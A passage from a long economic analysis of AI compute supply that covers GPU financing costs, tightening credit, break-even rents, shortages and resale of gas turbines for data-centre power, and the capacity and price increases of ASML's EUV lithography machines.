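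In November CoreWeave said it would not sell more unsecured bonds at current yields through 2027. Instead, it was planning a loan backed by customer contracts, with an investment-grade rating and a yield of 7% to 7.5%. The comparable loan in March had cost 5.9%. The cost of borrowing against a strong customer's contracts therefore rose by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, some of which probably reflects the Federal Reserve's rate increase in September. The yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose by more than 6 percentage points.

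### Banks reduce their exposure

Banks had also become more cautious by November and were selling some of their loans, though this doesn't mean they had stopped lending. The *Financial Times* reported that lenders were selling debt tied to data centres and chips, according to a Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026). The Dutch bank ING and France's Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million of data-centre debt, some of it for projects linked to Oracle. 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) connects the sales to fears of stricter regulation after the American midterm elections.

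The amount is small compared with CoreWeave's debt alone, and a bank that sells an old loan has room for a new one. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* reports that JPMorgan and Citigroup instead planned to keep their AI loans and pay investors to take on part of the default risk, which would free the banks to lend more. If investors demand a high price for taking that risk, the banks will have to charge more for their next loans.

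The terms of new loans are better evidence of a squeeze. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) cites a Reuters report that lenders were tightening terms even when hyperscalers guaranteed repayment. It also mentions postponed neocloud bond sales and stricter tests of borrowers' cash flow.

According to a news aggregator, lenders also cut advance rates on chips from 80% to 50%. That may be true of some loans, but it probably doesn't describe the whole market. An advance rate of 50% was not new in the autumn. *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, by lesbarclays, gave an example in spring 2026 with a normal range of 50–60%, rising towards 70% for strong contracts. Those percentages applied to the chip's value in an orderly sale, not its purchase price, so the loan in the example came to only about a third of the cost of a new H100.

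Data Gravity searched the credit agreement for CoreWeave's August loan and found no mention of an advance rate, an appraisal or a loan-to-value ratio. The agreement does define a "GPU Depreciated Amount", so it may limit the loan by the chips' accounting value instead. It is hard to compare 80% on one loan with 50% on another without knowing what each is a percentage of.

### What dearer and smaller loans do to rents

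Raising the interest rate from 7% to 15% in the break-even formula lifts A, the yearly payment per dollar of capital, from about 0.244 to 0.298. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, the owner must recover $22,899 a year instead of $19,633. The break-even rent rises 17%, from about $2.64 an hour to $3.08.

A higher break-even rent doesn't immediately raise the market rent. In early December, B200 owners were already charging far more than cost. A higher interest rate discourages new purchases, which raises rents only once the resulting shortage of machines becomes noticeable. If rents eventually settled at $3.08 instead of $2.64, customers would rent about 7% fewer hours, at the illustrative elasticity of −0.5.

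Few borrowers would pay 15% on the whole cost of a machine. If a lender advances 80% at 7% and the cloud company raises the other 20% at 15%, the average rate is 8.6% and the break-even rent is $2.72 an hour. At a 50% advance rate, the average rate is 11% and the break-even rent is $2.85. Cutting the advance rate from 80% to 50% therefore raises the break-even rent by about 5%, even if the lender's interest rate stays the same.

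The effect on the number of machines is much larger. On a $60,000 accelerator, cutting the advance rate from 80% to 50% raises the down payment from $12,000 to $30,000. A cloud company with $1 billion of its own money could buy about 83,000 accelerators before the cut but only about 33,000 after it. It may expect to make money on all 83,000, even at a higher interest rate, but it can't cover the down payments.

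Owners of chips already in data centres can gain from tight credit, because their old loans don't get more expensive and they face less new competition when their contracts come up for renewal. Tight credit limits CoreWeave's growth but also supports the rents on its existing machines.

### Was the autumn's rise in rents a credit squeeze?

Lenders' caution does not seem to have caused the increase in rents, because most of the known increases came before credit tightened. Fortune (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July, and that Intrator said on 11 August that prices for its newest chips were "setting new highs". Ornn's H100 index rose by 22% between early August and 7 September, five weeks before CoreWeave's bonds collapsed.

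H100 contract rates started rising in October 2025, when money was still easy to borrow. CoreWeave got its cheapest chip-backed loan on 31 March and had no trouble selling bonds in April. The rise in rates therefore began before the squeeze, even if the squeeze is dated from July, when yields first reached about 13%.

A squeeze and a boom both raise prices, but a squeeze should slow the growth of capacity, so quantities are also useful evidence. CoreWeave's revenue rose 42%, from $2.58 billion in the second quarter to $3.66 billion in the third. If every customer had immediately paid 25% more, that would still leave about 13% growth from other sources, such as more machines or newer ones. Most customers were on older contracts, so much more of the growth must have come from added capacity. CoreWeave's backlog of signed contracts also grew by $28.5 billion in the third quarter.

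A lending cut takes time to affect the supply of machines, because borrowers can often keep drawing on loans they have already arranged and they order servers months ahead. CoreWeave didn't reduce its planned spending for 2026 after October. Loans that lenders refused in October would mostly have paid for machines arriving in 2027. Tighter credit also doesn't shut down existing machines, which are usually worth running even if their owner goes bankrupt.

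The forward curve is another, less conclusive test. If lenders' caution means fewer new machines in 2027, it should raise rents for that year more than today's. But between May and November 2026, the B200's implied second-year price rose far less than its spot price, which fits a temporary surge in demand better. However, tight credit could also hold down the second-year price if cloud companies short of money accepted lower rates for long contracts.

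The evidence favours a demand boom. Tighter credit could have added a little in late October and November, mainly by making customers hurry to secure capacity, but it came too late to explain the increases from July to September.

Tighter lending could matter much more in 2027. Suppose installed capacity would otherwise grow by 15% a quarter, and a third of new machines would go to companies that depend on these loans. If those companies buy 60% fewer machines, as in the down-payment example, capacity grows by 12% a quarter instead. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, rents would be about 5% higher after one quarter than they would have been otherwise, and 24% higher after a year.

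These illustrative figures assume that nobody else buys the chips. Nvidia expected demand to exceed its supply in 2027, so other customers would probably take many of the chips. Total capacity would then shrink by less than in the example, and a larger share of it would belong to companies that didn't need the loans. Rents would also rise by less if start-ups that rent accelerators ran short of money too.

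### Prepayments and buyers with cash

IREN's loans show how a cloud company can keep growing when lenders won't cover enough of the cost. It arranged $3.6 billion at about 7.1% for its Microsoft contract and $2.4 billion at 9.0% for customers without an investment-grade rating. The 7.1% rate is Cape Fear Advisors' figure from IREN's annual report, while IREN's press release gives 6.0%, which leaves out fees. The gap of about two percentage points between the two loans is close to the gap between CoreWeave's March loan and its next one, which was for weaker customers.

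The weaker customers also pay much more in advance. Their prepayments cover 45–55% of the cost of the GPUs, compared with about a third for Microsoft. At $60,000 per accelerator, that is $27,000 to $33,000 from a weaker customer and $20,000 from Microsoft. If a lender advances 50% of the cost, a weaker customer's prepayment covers all or nearly all of the remaining $30,000. IREN could then buy the machines with almost none of its own money, but only for customers who can pay that much in advance.

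Prepaying costs some customers far more than others. If a start-up with a 15% annual cost of capital pays $30,000 up front and gets it back as equal yearly credits against its rent over three years, prepaying adds about 36 cents an hour to its effective rent. For a hyperscaler that can borrow at 5% and prepays $20,000, credited back the same way over five years, the extra cost is about 7 cents an hour.

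Many start-ups couldn't raise the money at a reasonable cost. Data Gravity describes a contract for 1,024 GPUs at $3.25 an hour each for four years, worth about $117 million. An unrated company might have to pay 25–30% of that in advance, or roughly $30 million, before using the GPUs to serve any customers.

CoreWeave relies on prepayments too. Global Data Center Hub (2026) found in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that customers advanced the company $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow. CoreWeave expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, nearly twice the new parent-level debt it planned to take on through 2027. In return for paying early, customers with spare cash get scarce capacity.

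The largest hyperscalers are in the strongest position because they can pay for much of their equipment out of operating cash and don't need a lender to approve each cluster. At a 5% cost of capital, the illustrative break-even rent is $2.53 an hour, 55 cents less than for a company paying 15%. But their cash has limits, and Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that Oracle, then Meta and then Google had turned to debt over the previous year. If lenders stay cautious, even hyperscalers that borrow may have to pay more for new capacity, though still less than a neocloud would.

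## Gas turbines and their resale

Even a company with cash and accelerators may have to wait for electricity, because in many places the grid won't be able to supply a data centre for years. The International Energy Agency, cited by Сизов, estimates that connecting 100 megawatts in Northern Virginia takes about seven years. Builders can lose customers over such delays. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out as the main customer of a data centre in Loughton, England, because the local network operator could not supply enough power until the early or mid-2030s.

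Many developers therefore burn natural gas on site. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy estimates that a data centre powered by converted jet engines can open within 24 months. Some developers plan to use their own generators only until the site is connected to the grid, an arrangement the industry calls bridge power.

Power generated on site is expensive. BNP Paribas estimates that electricity from a gas plant under construction for Meta in Ohio will cost $175 per megawatt-hour, Cryptopolitan reports, about twice what industrial customers usually pay. If each GPU needs 3.3 kilowatts, including cooling, its electricity would cost about 58 cents an hour instead of 29. The extra 29 cents is only 3% to 4% of the hourly rent for a B200 in early December, so developers care much more about when they get power than about its price.

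### Large turbines, small turbines and jet engines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that turn a generator. The heavy-duty turbines in large power stations can produce several hundred megawatts each. Many of these stations also use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. This arrangement, called a combined cycle, can turn about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity but takes years to build.

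Industrial turbines of roughly 5 to 50 megawatts are simpler and less efficient. Oil and gas companies have long used them on pipelines and offshore platforms. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted aircraft engines, usually of 30 to 60 megawatts. They are light and start within minutes. Сизов reports that converted jet engines are less efficient and more polluting than the turbines in ordinary gas plants, and that a site needs more of them for the same output.

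A data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines, and it needs less spare capacity if each turbine is small. A site that draws 400 megawatts could run on one 400-megawatt turbine, but it would need a second to cover breakdowns and maintenance. With 50-megawatt turbines it would need eight, plus perhaps two spares, so it would pay for 25% more capacity than it uses instead of 100% more.

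Elon Musk's AI company xAI has installed eight converted jet engines to avoid years of grid delays (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*). The supplier is ProEnergy, an American company that rebuilds a General Electric engine common on Boeing aircraft. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, ordered 13 ProEnergy units in April 2026 for delivery by summer 2027. Those 13 units have a combined capacity of 650 megawatts, which could run about 195,000 accelerators if no units are kept as spares.

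In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion* reported waits into the 2030s for turbines of this type. ProEnergy can probably deliver sooner because it overhauls used engine cores instead of waiting for new ones. Its output depends on how many used cores it can find.

### How long the queue is

The three largest turbine manufacturers are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power. GE Vernova reports its firm orders and slot reservations as a combined total. A slot reservation holds a place in the production queue for a customer that has not yet placed an order. The 2025 totals below come from GE Vernova's results, the next two from Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, and the last from Duprey (2026), *Shortage of Turbines Drives Market for Second-Hand Market for AI Data Centers*.

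| End of quarter | Gigawatts under contract |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 55 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 83 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 100 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 116 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 122 |

In the second quarter of 2026 the company signed contracts for 20 gigawatts and shipped only 3. New contracts fell to 11 gigawatts in the third quarter, but the queue still grew. At the current output of about 20 gigawatts a year, 122 gigawatts would take six years to build.

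GE Vernova plans to raise yearly output to 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 gigawatts by 2030. It also expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026. If output stays at 20 gigawatts in 2027 and reaches 27 in 2029, those contracts will fill its factories until about the end of 2031. This estimate fits its sales. In July it was taking reservations for 2031, and by the autumn it had sold some slots for 2032.

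The research firm Wood Mackenzie puts the wait for a new turbine in the United States at six years. Its worldwide figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026), are 110 gigawatts of orders at the end of 2025 and manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts a year. These figures imply a wait of less than two years. A six-year wait at that capacity would require about 390 gigawatts of orders.

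The 110 gigawatts probably leaves out most slot reservations. GE Vernova alone had 83 gigawatts under contract at that time, and a few months earlier 33 of its 62 gigawatts were reservations, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). Customers kept ordering in 2026, so anyone joining the queue now has more orders ahead of them.

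Worldwide capacity also overstates what an American buyer can get. American grids run at 60 hertz and most others at 50, and a large turbine works at only one of these frequencies. Factories may also fall short of their stated capacity because they lack parts. Wood Mackenzie identifies single-crystal blades as a key bottleneck. Manufacturers cast each blade as one crystal so that it keeps its shape in extreme heat. Jet engines need similar blades.

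### What used turbines sell for

Buyers who can't wait look for second-hand machines. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026) summarises prices that Reuters collected from brokers and consultants for a report published on 9 November. The last two rows show the price of a pair of 14.5-megawatt units from the manufacturer Solar Turbines, divided by their combined output.

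| Machine | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| New turbine | $2.0m–2.5m |
| Used turbine in good condition | $1.5m–1.7m |
| Refurbished turbine | About $1.3m |
| Two new Solar Turbines units ($35m) | $1.21m |
| The same units used ($12.5m) | $0.43m |

The $2.0 million to $2.5 million per megawatt for a "new turbine" probably covers more than the turbine, since it is closer to the price of a finished power station. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines alone to cost up to $600 per kilowatt, or $0.6 million per megawatt, by the end of 2027, about three times their 2019 price. It estimates that the turbine makes up 20% to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle project, which would put the whole project at $2 million to $3 million per megawatt.

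It is also unclear what the broker's prices for used and refurbished machines include. If they cover only the machine, used turbines may cost more than equivalent new ones. The Solar Turbines pair is the best comparison because both prices are for the same model. The used price was 36% of the new one, even though the new units would take five years to arrive.

A used machine can be this cheap in a shortage because the buyer gets fewer years of use and takes on more risk. Small industrial turbines typically need a major overhaul after about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years of continuous running. A machine close to that point will soon need expensive work, and the workshop may have a waiting list. The buyer also has to rely on the previous owner's maintenance records and may get no warranty.

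Fuel efficiency also matters if the buyer could get a better machine instead. An old turbine that converts 32% of its fuel into electricity needs about $120,000 more gas a year, per megawatt, than a new engine that converts 47%, assuming continuous use and gas at $4 per million British thermal units. The extra gas costs $1.2 million over ten years, possibly more than the buyer saved on the purchase, but only $240,000 over two years. A used machine therefore makes more sense as bridge power than as a permanent supply.

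Permit requirements can also reduce the advantage of immediate delivery. Reuters reports that air permits are delaying projects, and an older turbine may need new pollution controls to qualify for one. A developer could then have a turbine on site within months but be unable to run it.

Ana Amicarella, who runs the turbine service company EthosEnergy, says that asking prices for used turbines have risen. These prices can rise a lot and still be below the price of new turbines, which has also risen.

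### Buying a whole power station

Other buyers acquire power stations that are already running. Vistra, an American power producer, bought about 5,500 megawatts from Cogentrix in October 2026 for a net price of about $4 billion, or $0.73 million per megawatt. Proctor (2026), in *LS Power Buying Nearly 5 GW of Gas-Fired Generation From NRG*, reports another $4 billion sale, of six NRG plants, at about $0.8 million per megawatt. Duprey puts the price of NRG's older plants at $1.4 million per megawatt, which doesn't match the price in that sale.

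LS Power agreed to pay $860 million, or $1.42 million per megawatt, for a 606-megawatt combined-cycle plant near Houston, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Constellation on Sale of Natural Gas Power Plant in ERCOT* (2026).

All these plants sold for less per megawatt than the $2.0 million to $2.5 million Reuters gives for new equipment, even though they can generate electricity immediately. But Duprey reports that NRG expects to build new plants for about $1.0 million per megawatt, and the plant near Houston was expensive by that standard. One reason existing plants don't sell for more is that the sale adds no electricity to the grid. The plants already have customers, and a data centre elsewhere still needs a connection to use their output. Buyers mainly pay for what the plants can earn in the ordinary power market, so these prices are weak evidence of what a data centre would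 pay to open sooner.

### Buying a place in the queue

A developer can also take over someone else's order. On 31 August 2026 the Texas company Net Power took over a contract for a 123-megawatt gas plant from another developer, EMPower. It paid a $40 million premium and reimbursed EMPower for the $18.9 million it had already paid the builder, Saulsbury. The table uses the terms in Net Power's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator.

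| Item | Total | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Engines and related services | $99.9m | $0.81m |
| Construction and other equipment | $96.8m | $0.79m |
| Premium to EMPower | $40.0m | $0.33m |
| Total | $236.7m | $1.92m |

EMPower signed the contract in December 2025 and, less than nine months later, received about three times what it had paid the builder. The premium was 20% of the contract price and about 40% of the price of the engines. Net Power (2026) says it took 18 days to find the equipment and complete the deal.

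The plant will use ten piston engines from the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä, so the premium shows that turbines aren't the only generators in short supply. Net Power bought only contractual rights, and will own the engines once Wärtsilä has delivered them and Net Power has made the payments due. Its cost could rise because it must pay to redesign the plant for a different site in West Texas.

Work on the plant had stopped in July, and a $58.6 million payment for the engines was due on the day of the sale, so EMPower may have sold because it lacked money or a customer. Net Power had no signed customer for the electricity, though BIC Magazine's *Net Power signs agreements for additional power generation* reports that a prospective customer had agreed to reimburse some of the company's costs. Net Power had until 15 October to order the builder to start and to pay another $10.2 million. If it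 missed the deadline, it could lose the contract, and EMPower would keep the premium.

### What earlier power is worth

The premium is small compared with what accelerators can earn. Net Power paid about $325,000 per megawatt of generating capacity. IREN uses 1.6 gross megawatts for each IT megawatt, and at that ratio the price is $520,000 per IT megawatt. IREN's recent revenue is $20 million a year per IT megawatt, so less than ten days of revenue would cover it.

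Revenue overstates the benefit of getting power earlier, because the developer also has to buy its accelerators earlier. An IT megawatt costs about $11.2 million a year, assuming $75,000 per accelerator and the financing and running costs used for the break-even rent. That leaves $8.8 million a year, so the premium pays for itself if the plant opens about three weeks sooner. If the accelerators are already sitting idle, the owner loses about $17.6 million a year per megawatt, and opening 11 days sooner is enough to recover the premium.

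A data-centre developer could therefore pay much more than $325,000 per megawatt to open a year earlier, if it had everything else it needed. Most places in the queue are worth less than that. Net Power had not agreed a new construction schedule, so nobody could say how many months its premium would save. A plant also earns nothing from computing until the accelerators arrive and it has a permit and a gas supply.

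Buying turbines early can give a developer a considerable advantage if the project's other requirements are met. Joulent, the power business of the investment firm Engine No. 1, secured turbines for a project in West Texas years before it had customers. Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) reports that this helped it win a deal with Chevron and Microsoft. Joulent risked being left with turbines that nobody needed, and its customers avoided a wait of several years for turbines.

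### Why manufacturers expand slowly

Turbine manufacturers have been through a boom and bust before. American companies added roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired plants between 2000 and 2005, more than the market needed. Wholesale power prices fell, and lenders withdrew after the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Developers cancelled orders and resold turbines they had never installed. Demand for large turbines dropped again in the 2010s, and in 2017 General Electric, which then owned GE Vernova's business, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division.

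The order book may also overstate demand. A developer that needs 500 megawatts but doesn't trust any one delivery date could reserve 500 from each of three manufacturers. The industry would then count 1,500 megawatts of demand, 1,000 of which would disappear once the developer chose a manufacturer. Other developers reserve machines for sites that may never get a customer.

Crusoe's orders show how hard it is to tell. It ordered 29 jet-derived turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, a start-up that is also developing a supersonic airliner, then dropped the deal in September 2026. Crusoe had also ordered the 650 megawatts from ProEnergy and, TechSpot reports, nearly a gigawatt of turbines from GE Vernova. These orders may have been for different sites, and a Crusoe representative said it still planned to use the turbines. The cancellation could still affect Boom's suppliers. Baker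 Hughes (2026) announced in February that it would supply 25 generators for Boom's turbines, on top of the six Boom had already ordered.

If GE Vernova's new contracts fall to 15 gigawatts a year after 2026, and customers honour all 130 gigawatts it expects to have under contract by then, its planned expansion would stay fully used until about 2036. If a third of those contracts disappear, the expansion would be fully used only until around the end of 2033, which gives a production line that opens in 2030 about four years at full use. The company has good reason to consider a slowdown in orders, since Wood Mackenzie forecast in April that turbine orders would peak in 2026.

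Deposits discourage weak orders, because a customer that may never need the turbine risks losing its money. But they have to be large when a place in the queue is so valuable. For each megawatt, EMPower had paid about $154,000 and gained $325,000. A speculator that expected the same terms, and would lose its whole deposit if it found no buyer, would need only a 32% chance of finding one to break even. Raising that break-even chance to 80% would require a deposit of $1.3 million per megawatt, about four fifths of the price per megawatt of Net Power's plant.

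Manufacturers can also restrict who can take over an order. Saulsbury had to consent before Net Power could replace EMPower, and Wärtsilä did not commit to the new location. If a manufacturer refused all transfers, customers would have less reason to reserve slots for resale, but a developer whose project had failed could not pass its slot to someone ready to build.

Expanding slowly also keeps GE Vernova's prices high. The company expects its 2026 gas orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. Its power business had a margin of 21.4% before interest, tax and depreciation in the third quarter, up 8.3 percentage points from a year earlier. But it also has reason to sell more turbines, because each gigawatt of its largest models should bring in $500 million of high-margin service revenue over 20 years, and customers who can't get a turbine may buy from a competitor.

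*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that competitors Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are increasing production and that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is selling in the United States again. The Korean company Doosan Enerbility has an order for 1.9 gigawatts of turbines for xAI, according to SemiAnalysis' *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power*. New suppliers can shorten the wait for turbines, but they add to the risk of too much capacity once orders fall.

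### Alternatives to a gas turbine

Piston engines are the most visible alternative that data centres have adopted. Wärtsilä, which also makes ship engines, had signed contracts for 800 megawatts with American data centres when SemiAnalysis wrote about it. By November 2026 the figure was about 3 gigawatts. Piston engines don't need single-crystal blades, so they avoid one of the main bottlenecks in turbine production. Net Power says its engines can start quickly and follow changes in demand, and that its staff can service one while the other nine keep running. But a one-gigawatt site would need about 81 engines of the size Net Power is buying, plus spares.

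Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They produce little of the pollution that makes air permits hard to get, and a developer can add them in small blocks. They usually cost more to buy than turbines, and their cells need replacing every few years. For a data centre that would otherwise wait several years for power, the extra cost may still be small compared with the revenue lost by waiting.

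Steam turbines are an older alternative. A boiler burns the gas to make steam, which is much cooler than the combustion gas inside a gas turbine, so the blades are easier to make. A steam plant is slower to build than a set of engines and less efficient than a combined cycle, and it usually needs a lot of cooling water. Steam turbines are more useful at sites that already have gas turbines, where capturing the exhaust heat can increase electricity output by up to about half without using more gas.

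## ASML's lithography machines and their resale

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Manufacturers of the most advanced chips therefore have no comparable alternative, whereas a developer that can't get a gas turbine can buy piston engines instead. Customers want more machines in 2027 and 2028 than ASML plans to make, and some are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030.

### How the machines print a chip

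A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The chipmaker etches or adds material according to the pattern, then coats the wafer again and prints the next layer. The finest detail a machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process, and the table uses an assumed value of 0.35.

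| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 9 nm |

Immersion machines, the most capable of the older DUV type, have water between the lens and the wafer. They can print details finer than 50 nanometres by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time and can be slightly misaligned with the last. EUV machines often need only one exposure per layer. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so these machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin.

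Chipmakers use EUV for the finest layers and DUV for the others, so a new factory needs both. Most EUV machines in use are low-NA. According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July 2026 that memory manufacturers are also replacing multiple DUV exposures with single EUV ones. ASML expected its system sales to memory manufacturers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with just over 25% for advanced logic.

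### How many machines a gigawatt needs

A rough estimate of how many EUV machines it takes to supply a gigawatt of accelerators starts with the number of exposures. At 480 accelerators per IT megawatt, a gigawatt supports 480,000. Suppose each has two large logic dies, a wafer yields 40 good ones, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. The logic then takes 24,000 wafers and 480,000 exposures. If each accelerator also has 96 memory dies, with 350 good ones per wafer and four EUV exposures per wafer, the memory takes about 530,000 more exposures. Adding 50% for processors, networking chips and ordinary server memory brings the total to about 1.5 million exposures.

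ASML's next low-NA model, the NXE:3800F, is specified to process 260 wafers an hour, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Real production is slower because many layers need a longer exposure and machines stop for maintenance. At half the specified speed, one machine makes about 1.14 million exposures a year, so about 1.3 machines could supply a gigawatt of new accelerators every year. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which would raise the figure to about four machines.

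According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, ASML sold 48 EUV machines for €11.6 billion in 2025. That averages about €240 million each, including some high-NA machines, which cost more. The table converts this average to dollars at an assumed $1.15 per euro and compares the cost with Huang's $50 billion figure for a one-gigawatt data centre.

| Machines per gigawatt a year | Purchase price | Share of a $50bn data centre |
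|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $0.36bn | 0.7% |
| 4 | $1.1bn | 2.2% |

Even these shares are too high, because the machines can supply another gigawatt the following year. A gigawatt earns about $8.8 billion a year above break-even at the rents and costs used to value earlier power, which would cover the price of four machines in less than seven weeks. But ASML can't claim all of that money, because a gigawatt also needs scarce memory, packaging and electricity, whose suppliers want a share.

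AI accelerators probably use a minority of the EUV machines already installed. At its October 2026 pace, Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about $430 billion a year, equivalent to 11 to 17 gigawatts at $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. Making the chips for that capacity would take 14 to 69 machines, or 5% to 23% of the total if chipmakers have roughly 300 in use. The rest make phone and computer processors, other companies' AI chips and ordinary memory. Chipmakers can move some of this capacity to accelerators if accelerator buyers pay more, so ASML's output limits growth over several years more than the number of accelerators available next month.

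### How much ASML plans to build

ASML raised its plans twice between April and October 2026, and they still fell behind its customers' forecasts.

| Date of plan | Low-NA EUV machines in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | At least 60 | At least 80 | – |
| July | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study |
| October | About 65 | About 85 | More than 110, under study |

In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to add 30% to its low-NA capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. It had the same plans for immersion DUV machines, starting from about 130 in 2026. ASML had committed only to the 2027 increases, though Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* treats those for both years as settled.

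In July, Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, described 85 machines as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could make. But by October, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports, ASML expected its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and was looking for ways to expand further in 2028.

Fouquet said in trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist points out that interest in a future order isn't a sale and that forecasts can change before delivery. The forecasts may also count some demand twice. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each plan to increase their share of the HBM market, they can't all succeed, but each will ask ASML for the machines it would need.

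Producing 30% more machines each year increases the world's printing capacity by less than 30% a year, because most of that capacity is already installed. With 300 machines in use at the start of 2026, deliveries of 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would raise the total by 22% to 24% a year. Newer machines are also faster. Dassen said the machines delivered in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than those delivered in 2026, with only 30% more machines.

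ASML can also speed up machines that customers already own. Its revenue from service and upgrades was €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, above its July forecast of about €2.9 billion. An upgrade needs no new building and much less new equipment, so it can increase output sooner than a new machine.

### From an order to a GPU-hour

ASML depends on specialised suppliers for the parts that are hardest to make. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors, which it must polish to within a fraction of a nanometre, and Trumpf, also German, makes the high-power laser. Their output limits how many machines ASML can build, even when ASML has room to assemble more.

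The supply of Zeiss optics can also limit which model customers can buy. The older NXE:3600D needs its own optics, and Dassen expected ASML to use up nearly all of them in 2026. Any customer that wanted another 3600D would then have to buy a newer, more expensive machine.

By July 2026, ASML had sold nearly all of the low-NA machines it would make in 2027, so most chipmakers ordering then would have had to wait until 2028. They would also need a finished factory. Installing and testing a machine might take six months. An advanced wafer has roughly 80 printed layers, each taking a day to a day and a half, so it takes 80 to 120 days to finish. Packaging, server assembly and installation might add three months. A machine ordered in July 2026 would therefore produce its first rentable GPU-hours between early 2029 and early 2030.

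By then the rent that prompted the order may have fallen. The B200's spot price was $7.21 in November 2026, but if the decline implied by the forward curve continued, its average rent would be about $4.10 in the third year. A chipmaker that orders because rents are high is betting on the rent two or three years later, and current rent provides little information about that.

### The dispute over prices

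ASML has usually raised prices when a new model prints more wafers. 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports that the NXE:3800F will raise the speed from about 230 wafers an hour to 260, or 13%. The table shows how the machine's cost per wafer would change at different prices, taking €240 million as the price of the slower model.

| Price of the faster machine | Price increase | Change in machine cost per wafer |
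|---|---|---|
| €240m | None | −12% |
| €256m | 7% | −6% |
| €271m | 13% | None |
| €300m | 25% | +11% |

Under productivity-based pricing, the price is at most €271 million, and any lower price leaves the customer with part of the gain. In July 2026 ASML indicated that it wanted to charge for more than speed. *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026) describes this as an attempt to capture the value of all the machines' advantages. In a shortage, each wafer earns more, so a machine is worth more to its owner even if it prints the same number of wafers as before.

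Dassen said on the July call that the market gave ASML more flexibility on pricing than in the past, but that the effect would take time because customers order far ahead. In October ASML confirmed that it would raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, Tom's Hardware reports.

TSMC, ASML's largest customer, strongly opposed the increase, according to TechNews' *ASML 賺到盆滿缽滿還要漲價，最大客戶台積電強烈反對* (2026). Shilov (2026) says in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* that the increase could cost TSMC billions. This is plausible, because if TSMC bought 30 machines a year and paid €60 million more for each, its annual bill would rise by €1.8 billion.

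TSMC's choice of equipment has weakened its position. It considers high-NA machines too expensive, a UBS analyst noted on the July call, and has relied on low-NA machines instead. It therefore needs more exposures from the low-NA machines, whose price is about to rise. If that price rises far enough, high-NA machines, which ASML also makes, may become the cheaper choice for some layers. Intel already uses a high-NA machine to help produce some of its processors.

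Chinese chipmakers may be even less able to object. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, expects the price increase to affect them most because they have the fewest alternatives. They can't buy EUV machines, so any increase they face would be on DUV machines.

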